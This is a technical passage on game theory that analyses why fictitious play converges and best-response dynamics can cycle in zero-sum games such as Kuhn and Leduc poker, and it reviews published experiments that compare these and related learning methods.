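|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.081 |
| 140 | 0.25 | 0.034 |
| 440 | 0.75 | 0.014 |
| 1,340 | 0.25 | 0.006 |

To raise row 1's share of its choices from 1/4 to 3/4, the first player has to choose row 1 until the total number of rounds has about tripled. Each swing therefore takes roughly twice as long as all the play before it. For most of a swing, each player's best reply stays the same, and the gap falls in proportion to 1/t. At the end of the swing, the second player chooses column 1 or 2 for six rounds, which reverses which of the two rows is better. The gap rises briefly, for example from 0.081 after round 40 to 0.101 after round 47. Moon's simulation with random tie-breaking has the same swings over 10,000 rounds.

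### Why no tie-breaking rule can stop the swings

Moon's proof for the general case assumes, for contradiction, that the first player's average converges to an equilibrium strategy. In the games the theorem covers, the first player's equilibria fill a region in which every row has positive probability, and the second player has a constant column like column 3, whose payoff in every row equals the value of the game.

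Suppose first that the limit is inside the region. From some round on, the second player chooses only the constant column. This adds the same amount to every row's total, so any row that is behind stays behind, and the first player never chooses it again. But the limit gives every row positive probability, so the first player must keep choosing all of them.

This argument would fail if all the rows were level, because the first player could then choose any of them. Moon shows that the rows cannot become level while the average is in the equilibrium region. Suppose the second player's latest choice, a column other than the constant one, brought all the rows level. The row that was ahead before that choice, which the first player was choosing, must have gained the least from it. That row's payoff against the chosen column is less than the value of the game. The chosen column is therefore still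 better for the second player than the constant one, so the average is still outside the region.

For this reason the theorem requires the first player to start outside the region, as a player with no history does. In the example, the first player could instead start with a record of equally many choices of each row, against an opponent who has only chosen column 3. The two rows are tied and stay tied, so the first player can alternate between them, which keeps the average close to 1/2 and makes it converge.

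A limit on the edge of the region needs a different argument, because there the second player can keep deviating from the constant column. In the example, if the frequency of row 1 converged to 3/4, the second player would eventually use only columns 2 and 3. Every choice of column 2 favours row 2, so row 2 would end up permanently ahead of row 1, and the frequency of row 1 would fall to zero.

With more rows and columns, deviations to different columns could favour different rows. Moon proves that these effects never cancel exactly, because a mixture of deviations that favoured all rows equally would be a second equilibrium strategy for the second player, who has only one. The difference between the best and worst rows' totals therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of deviations. For the average to settle, the first player must still choose the worst row regularly, and that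 row can catch up only through further deviations. Over successive stretches of play, the number of deviations would then have to grow by a larger factor than the number of rounds, so deviations would eventually outnumber rounds, which is impossible.

Moon draws a practical conclusion for players who do not know the payoffs and see only their own record. If they keep learning until their average strategy stops changing, they would never stop in these games, even though their average gets arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria.

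### Does the theorem apply to Kuhn poker?

The first player's average strategy might also wander in Kuhn poker, where that player has many equilibrium strategies, but Moon's theorem does not apply because the second player has no plan that always gives exactly the value of the game. Every entry in the payoff table is a multiple of 1/6 and the value is −1/18, so no pair of plans gives exactly the value. The same is true after removing the bad choices that Kuhn identified, because the remaining payoffs are still multiples of 1/6 and the value is unchanged.

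The theorem's other assumption, that every plan has positive probability at equilibrium, also fails in Kuhn poker, where no equilibrium strategy uses a plan that folds the king. This assumption is not always necessary. Moon describes a game that violates it, and in simulations from an empty record the average still does not appear to settle, though it does from another starting point.

Moon's three-row game is a closer comparison because the first player's equilibria form a line segment, as they do in Kuhn poker when written as behaviour strategies. Moon ran fictitious play on it for 10,000 rounds with random tie-breaking. In one run the average seemed to settle near the middle of the segment, and in another it kept drifting along the segment. Moon could not determine whether the average converges, and the theorem does not establish whether it does in Kuhn poker.

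## Why can replying only to the latest strategy cycle for ever?

In fictitious play, each new reply moves the average less than the one before, and the duality gap closes in the long run. Best-response dynamics discards the old strategy in every round, so its steps never get shorter. In Kuhn poker, the strategies keep changing for ever, and the duality gap of the latest pair stays above a fixed positive level. Several papers prove that a different process, also called "best-response dynamics", converges in every zero-sum game.

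### Two processes with one name

In economics the name usually refers to a process in continuous time. Gilboa and Matsui (1991), in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, imagine a large population whose members meet at random to play a game. In any short interval, only a small share of them notice how the others are playing and switch to a best response, so the population's mix of strategies drifts gradually. With two players the equations are

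dx/dt = BR₁(y) − x,  dy/dt = BR₂(x) − y.

This gradual process can also cycle in games that are not zero-sum. Gilboa and Matsui give a game in which the behaviour that persists never includes a Nash equilibrium. In zero-sum games the process converges, and Hofbauer and Sorin (2006) prove in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games* that the duality gap falls at least as fast as e^(−t). In a game with finitely many plans, the gap falls at exactly that rate.

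Continuous best-response dynamics is continuous fictitious play with time rescaled. Fictitious play has the same equations with the right-hand sides divided by t, because an average over a longer past changes more slowly. Measuring time by s = ln t removes this factor and turns the 1/t rate into e^(−s). Cutting the gap to a hundredth of its value at time 1 takes fictitious play until time 100, while best-response dynamics takes about 4.6 units of time. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) points out that the two follow paths of the same shape.

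Programs that solve games work in rounds, and there the name usually means a full switch. One formula covers all the versions:

new strategy = (1 − α) × old strategy + α × best response.

A step of α = 1/(t+1) gives fictitious play, a very small constant α approximates the continuous process, and α = 1 switches fully to the best response. Hofbauer and Sorin show that, for any chosen distance, a small enough constant step eventually keeps the strategies within that distance of the equilibria, though generally not at equilibrium. This agrees with Heinrich and Silver's experiments, where constant steps made exploitability level off.

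The guarantee does not extend to α = 1. After a step of size α, the new gap is 1 − α times the old gap, plus whatever the players could gain by switching from their replies to plans that are now better. With a full switch, only the second term is left. It is zero only if both replies are still best responses after the switch, which makes them a pure equilibrium. Otherwise a gap remains, and the players have kept none of their earlier progress in reducing it.

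The term "best-response dynamics" also has a third usage. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, 2024) uses it for an update with a step of 1/(k+1) in round k, which is fictitious play. When a paper states a convergence result for best-response dynamics, it therefore helps to check the step size first.

### A four-step cycle

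A game with two plans per player is enough to see the full switch fail. The entries are the first player's winnings:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

The first player wants the row number to match the column number, and the second player wants them to differ. At equilibrium each player chooses their first option with probability 2/5, and the value is 1/5. Suppose they start at row 1 and column 1 and reply simultaneously:

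| Round | First player | Second player | First player wins | Gap of this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | row 1 | column 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | row 1 | column 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | row 2 | column 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | row 2 | column 1 | −1 | 3 |

In round 5 the players are back at row 1 and column 1, and everything repeats.

If the rule for breaking ties depends only on the current pair of plans, that pair determines the next one. There are finitely many pairs, so one must eventually recur, and the run repeats from then on. It can stop changing only at a pair of plans that are best responses to each other, which is a pure equilibrium. For this reason Roth (2017), in *When do Best Response Dynamics Converge*, observes that if the dynamics converge, they converge to a pure equilibrium. This game has none, so the run must cycle. The argument doesn't apply to fictitious play, because its next reply depends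 on the averages, which move by smaller and smaller steps.

If the players take turns, the cycle is shorter but still never ends. Play alternates between row 1 with column 2 and row 2 with column 1, and the first player loses 1 every round because the second player always replies to the row just chosen. Simultaneous play is two such runs interleaved. The first player's strategy in round t + 1 replies to the second player's in round t, which replied to the first player's in round t − 1, so the first player's choices in odd rounds never influence the same player's choices in even rounds.

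### Why averaging afterwards does not help

Each player uses each option in half the rounds, so the average strategies tend to (1/2, 1/2) instead of the equilibrium (2/5, 3/5). Against an even mix of columns, row 1 earns 1/2 and row 2 earns 0. Against an even mix of rows, column 1 concedes 1/2 and column 2 concedes 0. The duality gap of the average strategies is therefore exactly 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 after every fourth round, and it tends to 1/2 as play continues.

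The two players' average regrets add up to the same number, 1/2. Over a cycle the first player wins an average of 1/4 per round, but playing row 1 every time would have won 1/2. The second player loses an average of 1/4 per round and could have lost 0. Each player's total regret therefore grows by an average of 1/4 per round for as long as the run lasts.

The averages miss the equilibrium because a best response depends only on which option is better, not by how much. If the 2 in the payoff table is replaced by any number M above 1, the replies follow the same four steps, so the averages still tend to (1/2, 1/2). But the equilibrium probability of the first option is now 2/(M+3), and the gap of the averages tends to (M−1)/2. With M = 17, the equilibrium probability is 1/10 and the gap tends to 8. Fictitious play adds up payoffs over all rounds, so a larger advantage takes more rounds to reverse,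 and this brings the frequencies to their equilibrium values.

With M = 1 the game is matching pennies, and an even mix happens to be the equilibrium. Similarly, two rock-paper-scissors players who both start with rock move to paper, then scissors, then rock again, so they use each action a third of the time, which is also the equilibrium. Schmid warns that this could lead someone to conclude that averaging always works, and gives a two-by-two counterexample in which the averages also end up at an even mix but the equilibrium is (2/3, 1/3).

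### Kuhn poker by hand

The same cycle appears in Kuhn poker. Suppose the first player always bets the king and opens with a check when holding the queen. The second player always bets the king after a check and calls a bet with it, never bets the queen, and never calls with the jack. Each player then has two decisions left, whether to bluff with the jack and whether to call with the queen. If two actions are equally good, the player keeps the current one.

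| Round | First player | Second player | First player wins | Gap of this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bets jack, folds queen | checks jack, folds queen | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 2 | bets jack, folds queen | bets jack, calls with queen | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | checks jack, calls with queen | bets jack, calls with queen | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | checks jack, calls with queen | checks jack, folds queen | −1/6 | 1/3 |

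Here is how the players get from each round to the next:

1. After round 1, the first player has no reason to change. Bluffing works because the queen folds, and folding the queen is right because only a king bets. The second player has two improvements available. Bluffing with the jack now wins, since the first player checks only the queen and folds it. Calling with the queen breaks even, since a bet is equally likely to be a jack or a king, while folding loses a chip.
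2. After round 2, the first player stops bluffing, because the second player calls with the queen. The first player also starts calling with the queen, because the second player bluffs. The second player's replies to the unchanged first player stay the same.
3. After round 3, the second player stops bluffing, because the first player calls. The second player also folds the queen, because only a king opens with a bet.
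4. After round 4, the first player can bluff again and should fold the queen again, which restores round 1.

These replies are best responses in the full game of Kuhn poker. The only tie in the first player's choices that could change the run is with the king, where betting and checking earn the same against both of the second player's strategies.

If we list only the four plans that appear, and count in sixths of a chip, the first player's winnings are

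| | Second player bets jack, calls with queen | Second player checks jack, folds queen |
|---|---|---|
| First player bets jack, folds queen | −3 | 1 |
| First player checks jack, calls with queen | 1 | −1 |

This is the earlier game with M = 3 and the players' roles exchanged. At its equilibrium, each player uses their first plan a third of the time, and this is also an equilibrium of full Kuhn poker (the one with a = 1/3). Every plan needed for equilibrium has therefore appeared by round 3, but each player keeps using their two plans equally often. The duality gap of the average strategies tends to (3−1)/2 = 1 in units of a sixth of a chip, or about 0.167 chips.

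In the earlier example of Kuhn poker with alternating moves, best-response dynamics keeps repeating the same two rounds, and the gap of its averages is 1/6 (about 0.167) after every second round. Fictitious play from the same start also had a gap of 0.167 after round 4, but its gap had fallen to 0.074 by round 9.

### How close a pure strategy can get

In Kuhn poker, the last iterate never comes close to equilibrium, whatever the starting point, because its duality gap is always at least 1/6. The oracle returns pure strategies, and every payoff between two pure strategies is a multiple of 1/6. A best response to a pure strategy can also be pure, so both terms of the gap are multiples of 1/6. The first term cannot be below the value of the game, −1/18, so it is at least 0, and the second cannot be above −1/18, so it is at most −1/6.

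You can raise this bound by checking the second player's sensible plans one at a time:

| Second player's plan | Best response to it wins |
|---|---|
| checks jack, folds queen | 1/6 |
| checks jack, calls with queen | 1/6 |
| bets jack, folds queen | 1/3 |
| bets jack, calls with queen | 1/6 |

Calling with the jack, folding the king, checking the king after a check or betting the queen after a check never lowers the best response's winnings. The first term is therefore at least 1/6, and the gap of any pair of pure strategies is at least 1/3. Rounds 3 and 4 of the run above reach this minimum. In papers that average the gap over the two players, this minimum is an exploitability of 1/6.

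This lower limit on the duality gap also applies to the latest replies in fictitious play, so the last iterate's measured gap cannot fall below it under either procedure. This does not matter for fictitious play, because its output is the average strategy. Other poker games without a pure equilibrium also have a positive minimum gap over pairs of pure strategies, because there are finitely many such pairs and none has a gap of zero.

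Starting at the equilibrium does not prevent cycling. Several plans tie for best against an equilibrium strategy, and if the oracle returns only one of them, the players leave the equilibrium in the next round. The oracle could return a mixture of the tied plans instead, but every such mixture earns the same against the current opponent, so the best-response calculation does not identify the proportions that would keep the opponent indifferent.

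### When a pure equilibrium exists

The lower bound no longer holds when the game has a pure equilibrium, but the players may still never reach that equilibrium. Schmid adds a fourth action, water, to rock-paper-scissors. Water draws against everything, so both players choosing water is an equilibrium. Two players who start with rock still cycle through rock, paper and scissors for ever, because each of these loses to another action and only draws against water. Even players who start with water may switch to another action, since every action draws against water.

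A similar case occurs in Kuhn poker, which has a pure equilibrium when the bet is at least twice the ante. In that equilibrium, the first player checks every card and never calls with the queen, and the second player bets only with the king. If the bet is three antes, the players take turns replying, and the second player starts at the equilibrium strategy, then the first player is indifferent between betting and checking the king.

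Whether the procedure converges here depends only on how the first player chooses between betting and checking the king when both earn the same. Suppose the first player bets in a tie. A check now rules out the king, so the second player starts bluffing with the jack. The first player responds by calling with the queen and checking the king to catch the bluffs, and the second player stops bluffing. Betting and checking the king then earn the same again, and the cycle repeats. If the first player instead keeps the current action in a tie, they continue to check the king and the players settle at the equilibrium.

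Replying only to the latest strategy can cycle even when no cards are hidden. Schmid describes a game of perfect information in which the first player goes left or right and the second player then replies. A best response to "left" only has to play well after left, so it may include a terrible choice after right. The first player then switches to right, and the second player fixes that choice but may spoil the one after left, which can start the cycle again. Both the latest strategies and their averages remain highly exploitable in this game.

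In games with perfect information, the cycling stops if every best response also makes the best choice at positions that play doesn't reach. The last decisions in the tree are then correct after one reply, the decisions before them after the next, and so on back to the start. This fails in poker because the right choice at a last decision depends on how the opponent played earlier, and the opponent's best earlier play depends in turn on that choice.

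Results on random games suggest that best-response dynamics often fails to converge. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) cites a theorem by Wiese and Heinrich that, when payoffs are drawn at random, the fraction of games in which best-response dynamics reaches a pure equilibrium tends to zero as the number of players or strategies grows. Poker payoffs are far from random, so the theorem is weak evidence about any particular poker game.

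Cycles are common even in *potential games*, where a single function gives each player's gain from changing strategy, so a pure equilibrium always exists. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) prove that in random two-player potential games with enough actions, simultaneous replies quickly enter a cycle of length two between a pair of equilibria. This can happen because simultaneous play interleaves two alternating runs, as described earlier. Each run can settle at its own equilibrium, and simultaneous play then combines one player's strategy from the first equilibrium with the other player's strategy from the second. Taking turns would prevent this kind of cycle, but not the one in Kuhn poker.

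### Both procedures as learning without regularization

Fictitious play and best-response dynamics are also extreme cases of two standard learning methods. Let uₛ be the list of payoffs that a player's plans would have earned in round s, and write ⟨uₛ, x⟩ for what a mixed strategy x would have earned. *Follow-the-regularized-leader* chooses

xₜ₊₁ = the x that maximises Σₛ≤ₜ ⟨uₛ, x⟩ − R(x)/η.

The first part is the total payoff in all rounds so far. The *regularizer* R pulls the strategy towards a fixed central one, often the uniform mixture, as *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) explains. The step size η sets how weak the pull is. *Mirror descent* uses only the latest payoffs, but charges the player for moving away from the current strategy:

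xₜ₊₁ = the x that maximises ⟨uₜ, x⟩ − D(x, xₜ)/η,

where D measures the distance between two strategies.

Without its second term, the first formula gives the plan with the highest total payoff so far, which is why researchers in online learning call fictitious play *follow the leader*. Without its penalty, the second formula gives the best response to the opponent's latest strategy, as in best-response dynamics. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested both procedures as the limits of the regularized methods for very large step sizes, and they note that best-response dynamics may not converge.

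Whether η must go to infinity for mirror descent to reproduce the four-step cycle depends on how D measures distance. If D is half the squared straight-line distance, a player in the two-by-two game moves ηd/2 of probability to the plan that earned more in the last round, or whatever is left on the other plan if that is less. Here d is the difference between the two plans' payoffs. It is always at least 2 in this game, so any step size η of 1 or more moves all the probability at once, and mirror descent reproduces the cycle exactly.

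The result is different with a distance based on entropy. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) restates the known result that mirror descent and follow-the-regularized-leader coincide for regularizers whose slope becomes infinite at the edge of the strategy set, such as entropy. The penalty for returning to an almost abandoned plan is then very large, so the current strategy preserves a record of all past payoffs. Suppose plan 1 earns 3 more than plan 2 in one round and 2 less in the next. With a large step size, the entropy version stays with plan 1, as fictitious play would, because plan 1 is still ahead by 1 in total, whereas the straight-line version switches to plan 2.

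A method regularized with entropy can also come to resemble fictitious play over time. It gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(η × total payoff). This is a *smoothed best response* to the average payoffs, with probabilities proportional to e^(average payoff/τ) and a temperature of τ = 1/(ηt). As Faizal and colleagues note, a smoothed best response approaches an exact one as τ falls to zero. With a fixed step size η, the temperature falls every round because the regularizer matters less relative to the accumulated payoffs.

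The continuous-time version of this method is the *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary biology in which successful strategies spread. In *Time Average Replicator and Best Reply Dynamics*, Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat prove that its time average follows continuous best-response dynamics, apart from a disturbance that dies away. The usual step size in online learning keeps the regularizer strong for longer. Lazarsfeld and colleagues point out that a step size of about 1/√T, for a run of T rounds, gives the regularizer a weight of about √T, so a new plan needs a lead of that order in total payoff before a player moves most of the way to it.

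## What have experiments on Kuhn and Leduc poker found?

In theory, the average strategies of fictitious play approach equilibrium at an unknown speed, while best-response dynamics can cycle forever. Experiments on small poker games agree with both predictions. But a plot of the duality gap can make a procedure look much more or much less stable than it is, depending on which strategies the experimenters measured and how they averaged them.

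### Both procedures on the same games

Chakrabarti and colleagues ran both procedures on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice, in which each player rolls a hidden die and the players take turns raising a claim about all the dice. Each method had a budget of 10,000 oracle calls per player on average. They compared eight methods:

- Fictitious play and best-response dynamics each make one call per round, so they ran for 10,000 rounds.
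- The *optimistic* versions of these two use the opponent's latest strategy as a forecast of the next one. Optimistic fictitious play counts the latest payoffs twice. Optimistic best-response dynamics doubles the latest payoffs and subtracts those of the round before.
- *Follow the perturbed leader* adds random noise to the total payoffs before computing a best response. It can do this several times per round and average the replies. It also has an optimistic version.
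- Two new away-step methods, one plain and one optimistic, use one or more calls per round to approximate a regularized update.

For each method, Chakrabarti and colleagues tried the last iterate and three kinds of average. With uniform weights, every round counts equally. With linear weights, round t counts in proportion to t, so the second half of a run gets three quarters of the total weight. With quadratic weights, it gets seven eighths. They also tried 14 step sizes or noise levels for the methods that use them, and nine limits on the number of calls per round. They then plotted the setting that generally performed best in each game, which led to these choices of output:

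| Method | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | uniform | uniform | uniform |
| Optimistic fictitious play | linear | uniform | linear |
| Best-response dynamics | quadratic | quadratic | last iterate |
| Optimistic best-response dynamics | quadratic | linear | last iterate |
| Perturbed leader | last iterate | uniform | last iterate |
| Optimistic perturbed leader | last iterate | uniform | last iterate |
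| Away-step method | quadratic | quadratic | last iterate |
| Optimistic away-step method | quadratic | last iterate | last iterate |

The optimistic away-step method did best in all three games. Optimism helped every method except best-response dynamics.

Fictitious play did best with uniform weights, the only ones that Robinson's theorem covers. Moon's game with two rows and three columns shows how other weights can fail. In this game, the first player repeats one row until the total number of rounds has about tripled. At the end of such a run, the row's frequency is 3/4 with uniform weights, and playing it that often is still an equilibrium strategy. With linear weights the frequency is about 0.9, and the second player can then hold the first player's payoff to 0.1, below the game's value of 1/4. The gap of the linearly weighted average therefore keeps returning to about 0.15, while the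 gap of the uniform average tends to zero.

Averaging the strategies from the four-round cycle in Kuhn poker described earlier cannot bring best-response dynamics to equilibrium. Late in a run, all three averaging schemes give neighbouring rounds almost the same weight, so every average approaches the same even mix of the cycle's four rounds, which has a duality gap of about 0.167 chips.

The earlier two-by-two game suggests why optimism didn't help. The row that does better against the opponent's latest plan does worse against the other plan, so doubling the latest payoffs and subtracting the previous ones never changes which row looks better. The cycle therefore stays the same.

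### Which curves were erratic?

In Kuhn poker and liar's dice, the perturbed-leader methods reached strategies with small duality gaps, then returned to ones with large gaps. Chakrabarti and colleagues called this behaviour erratic and attributed it to using the last iterate as the output. For Kuhn poker, they mention only the plain version in the text, but in their settings they list the last iterate for the optimistic version too. Their remark concerned only the perturbed-leader methods. Fictitious play appears in the same plots with uniform averaging.

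In an appendix comparing the outputs for every method, they also described both fictitious play and the perturbed-leader methods as "extremely erratic" in Kuhn poker and liar's dice when judged by the last iterate or with *restarts*. A restart discards the average and begins a new one whenever the gap has halved.

The last iterate of a perturbed-leader method can come close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker because the chosen setting made three oracle calls per round and averaged the three resulting plans. A pair of pure strategies always has a gap of at least 1/3 in this game, but an average of three plans can use probabilities of 1/3. The second player's equilibrium strategy bluffs with the jack with probability 1/3 and calls with the queen with probability 1/3, so the average matches it when one of the three plans bluffs with the jack and one calls with the queen. Two of the first player's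 equilibrium strategies, those with a = 0 and a = 1/3, also use only multiples of 1/3. One round's random draws could therefore produce an exact equilibrium, but the next round's draws probably would not.

In liar's dice, the perturbed-leader algorithm made only one best-response call per round under the chosen settings, so its last iterates were pure strategies. Their small duality gaps imply that liar's dice, unlike Kuhn poker, has pairs of pure strategies close to equilibrium.

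Restarting the average can also make the duality gap jump. The first strategy in a new average has a weight of 1, so just after a restart the average in fictitious play is a single pure strategy. In Kuhn poker, the gap must then jump back to at least 1/3. The players still respond to the whole history, so a restart affects only the reported average, and its duality gap can jump while the ordinary average improves steadily.

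### Does choosing the best setting favour erratic curves?

It probably does, although the size of the effect depends on what counts as the best performance, which Chakrabarti and colleagues do not define precisely. If they mean the lowest gap at any point, a curve can rank first because of a single dip. An unstable curve can also rank first on the final gap if the run happens to stop when its gap is low.

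If the last iterate has a very small gap in one round out of 20, a single run has a 5% chance of ending on such a round. But 14 noise levels and nine limits on calls give 126 settings for the last iterate alone. If all of them behaved this way independently, the chance that at least one would end on such a round would be 1 − 0.95¹²⁶, or 99.8%. For fictitious play, there were only four outputs to choose from, and the uniform average changes little from one round to the next.

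Rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds (the starting points of a program's random numbers) would remove this advantage. Chakrabarti and colleagues do not mention doing this, and their description of the experiments does not give the number of seeds.

The selection does not undermine the main result, because it mostly makes the perturbed-leader methods look better, and they still did worse than the optimistic away-step method. The away-step methods also generally stayed ahead in Leduc poker and liar's dice when all methods used the same averaging scheme. The comparison was less clear in Kuhn poker, where the unstable methods often found strategies with a small gap. So the perturbed-leader curves for Kuhn poker and liar's dice don't reliably show how good a strategy you would get by stopping at an arbitrary round. The curves for these methods in Leduc poker don't have this problem,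 because the selection favoured uniform averages there.

### Tests of extensive-form fictitious play in 2015

Heinrich and colleagues had already tested fictitious play in Leduc poker in 2015. In the test described earlier, they compared XFP with action-by-action averaging. They ran each version five times from random starting strategies for 400,000 rounds and measured the full duality gap after every round. All five XFP runs came much closer to equilibrium than the runs with action-by-action averaging. Both versions used exact best responses, so the difference came from the averaging.

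Another experiment compared XFP with fictitious self-play, which learns from sampled hands, giving each method 300 seconds. XFP was clearly better in ordinary Leduc poker, but it learned more slowly than the sampled method in a version with 60 cards. XFP processes every pair of hidden cards, so its computation per round grows with the square of the number of cards. Going from 6 to 60 cards multiplies that computation by about 100, while the number of information sets grows only about tenfold.

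The sampled method also did better in "river poker", the last betting round of limit Texas hold'em with the public cards fixed. It has about 10 million positions but only around 4,000 information sets. In one version, every private hand was equally likely. In the other, an expert player supplied realistic probabilities. The first player had a 99% chance of holding a hand from a selected 16% of hands, and the second player's hand probably came from a selected 31%.

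With the expert's probabilities, the sampled method reached a gap of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. The sampled method's gap was more than 40% lower than when all hands were equally likely. XFP did about equally well in both versions because it spends as much time on unlikely hands as on likely ones.

Heinrich and colleagues tuned the sampled method by hand on ordinary Leduc poker and kept the same settings for the other games, so its advantage in the larger games did not come from tuning it for each one.

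### Neural fictitious self-play against deep Q-learning

In 2016, Heinrich and Silver tested neural fictitious self-play, which uses two neural networks, in Leduc poker. Their best result was an exploitability of 0.06, which XFP typically reaches after about 1,000 rounds. Larger networks did better than smaller ones.

Heinrich and Silver define exploitability as an average payoff, which suggests a full gap of 0.12, but their remark relating it to approximate equilibria doesn't fit this definition. Either way, the gap is less than 3% of the full gap of 4.74 for uniformly random play.

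They compared it with a deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement-learning method known for playing Atari games. A DQN estimates the payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Apart from some random exploration, the DQN players always used their latest approximate best response. A second network recorded each player's average strategy without influencing play. This set-up resembles best-response dynamics, except that a DQN player learns from a memory of many past hands and so responds to a mixture of its opponent's past strategies.

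Heinrich and Silver tried DQN with 12 combinations of three learning rates, two amounts of exploration and two kinds of memory. Even in the best case, DQN's latest strategy was highly exploitable and its average strategy did not approach equilibrium. They explained that DQN players generate experience from a narrow and rapidly changing set of situations. In neural fictitious self-play, players mostly use their slowly changing average strategies, so the training data also change slowly.

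The comparison may have put DQN at a disadvantage, because Heinrich and Silver had tuned neural fictitious self-play by hand and kept its other settings for DQN. DQN also chooses actions deterministically, so the exploitability of its latest strategy is weak evidence about learning methods that can randomise.

Their runs of XFP with constant step sizes, described earlier, test best-response dynamics more directly. Runs with larger steps improved faster at first but ended at a higher exploitability. They concluded from the runs with a step size of 1 that best-response dynamics does not generally converge in games with hidden information.

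In limit Texas hold'em, the only available comparison was through matches between programs. The tested version of the player always took the action its average strategy made most likely. It lost 52.1, 17.4 and 13.6 mbb/h to the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with margins of error of about 9. Folding every hand would lose 750 mbb/h. These results show strong play against the three programs but do not measure exploitability, which could be high for a player that never randomises.

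### Schulze's algorithm and regret minimization

Schulze compared XFP with two methods that work on each information set separately: the generalized fictitious-play algorithm described earlier and the basic version of counterfactual regret minimization. Both methods use U(I, a), the average payoff of action a once play has reached information set I, if both players follow their current strategies afterwards.

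Schulze's algorithm picks the action with the highest U at each information set and averages these choices over the rounds. Counterfactual regret minimization instead keeps a regret for each action, averaged over all rounds:

Rₙ(I, a) = average of P(I) × [U(I, a) − U(I)].

Here P(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices allow play to reach I, and U(I) is the average payoff of the player's current strategy there. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. For example, regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Schulze's algorithm would choose a single action in that round, so only its average strategy would mix actions.

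The test game with 100 possible hands extends a poker model by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It is deeper than the original model, so a player's own earlier choices can affect which information sets they reach. Schulze ran each method once, starting from random strategies, and measured the full gap every 10,000 rounds. The gaps were similar in size and fell at similar rates, and the methods needed similar amounts of computation per round.

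The strategies kept drifting among infinitely many equilibria as the duality gap fell. When Schulze required every action to have a probability of at least 1%, the drift stopped and both kinds of fictitious play converged much faster. All three methods also converged much faster when the players took turns updating.

One run per method is too few to rank methods that performed so similarly. The experiment also leaves out later improvements to counterfactual regret minimization, such as CFR+, so it does not compare fictitious play with the best regret-based methods of 2023.

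### Where deep methods stand now

Researchers later based many neural-network methods on fictitious play and regret minimization, partly because they expected simpler learning methods to fail. *Policy-gradient* methods, for example, directly raise the probabilities of actions that earn more. If two players do this without safeguards, their strategies can cycle or diverge, much as they can under best-response dynamics.

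Rudolph and colleagues suspected that well-tuned policy-gradient methods would nevertheless do as well as the specialised ones. One of these methods, magnetic mirror descent, shows why. At each information set it chooses

πₜ₊₁ = the π that maximises E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − KL(π, πₜ)/η.

The first term is the average value of an action A drawn from π. KL measures how different two strategies are. The second term pulls π towards a fixed strategy ρ, often the uniform one, and the third keeps π close to the current strategy πₜ. Without these penalties, the method would switch completely to the action that currently looks best. More widely used methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), also reward randomness and limit the size of each change.

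Rudolph and colleagues compared seven methods on liar's dice and four versions of hex and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with three seeds each, then ran the best five settings again with ten new seeds. This made 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, each with 10 million training steps. The final results come only from the new runs, so they don't include lucky scores from tuning.

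| Approach | Methods | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | magnetic mirror descent, PPO, phasic policy gradient | lowest overall, with the three roughly equal |
| Fictitious play | neural fictitious self-play | close to or equal to the policy-gradient methods in a few cases, usually higher |
| Learning with altered payoffs | R-NaD | close to or equal to the policy-gradient methods in a few cases, usually higher |
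| Best responses to an equilibrium over earlier replies | policy-space response oracles | mostly much higher, but found exact equilibria in one version of hex on some seeds |
| Regret minimization | ESCHER | much higher in every game |

The policy-gradient methods also won or drew their matches against the other methods. But Rudolph and colleagues stress that they have not proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only the original version of neural fictitious self-play. Preliminary runs suggested that all the methods would keep improving after 10 million steps. The policy-gradient methods started with a reward for randomness that earlier work had found effective in such games.

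The experiment does not include Leduc poker, which Rudolph and colleagues consider a poor test for deep methods. A program sees Leduc's few information sets repeatedly and can learn precise probabilities for each one, whereas in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen. The 2016 result therefore shows that neural fictitious self-play can approach equilibrium in a small game, but gives little evidence of how the method compares with others in large games.

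Policy gradients also have some theoretical support. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved the first best-iterate convergence guarantee for policy gradients in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The *best iterate* is the strategy in a run that comes closest to equilibrium, here the equilibrium of a game with an added regularization term. A run can meet such a guarantee and still move away from equilibrium afterwards, as the perturbed-leader curves do.

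Researchers have continued to develop both approaches. Kubíček and colleagues' 2026 method is a regularized policy gradient, while *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) combines neural networks with regret minimization. The 2025 comparison includes neither method, so it doesn't show which approach is best now.

### How to read a gap curve

The meaning of a duality gap curve depends on whether it describes the last iterate, an average with particular weights, or an average with restarts. In Kuhn poker, the gap of fictitious play's last iterate never falls below 1/3, even though the uniform average converges. A curve of the smallest gap so far can never rise, so it doesn't show any oscillations.

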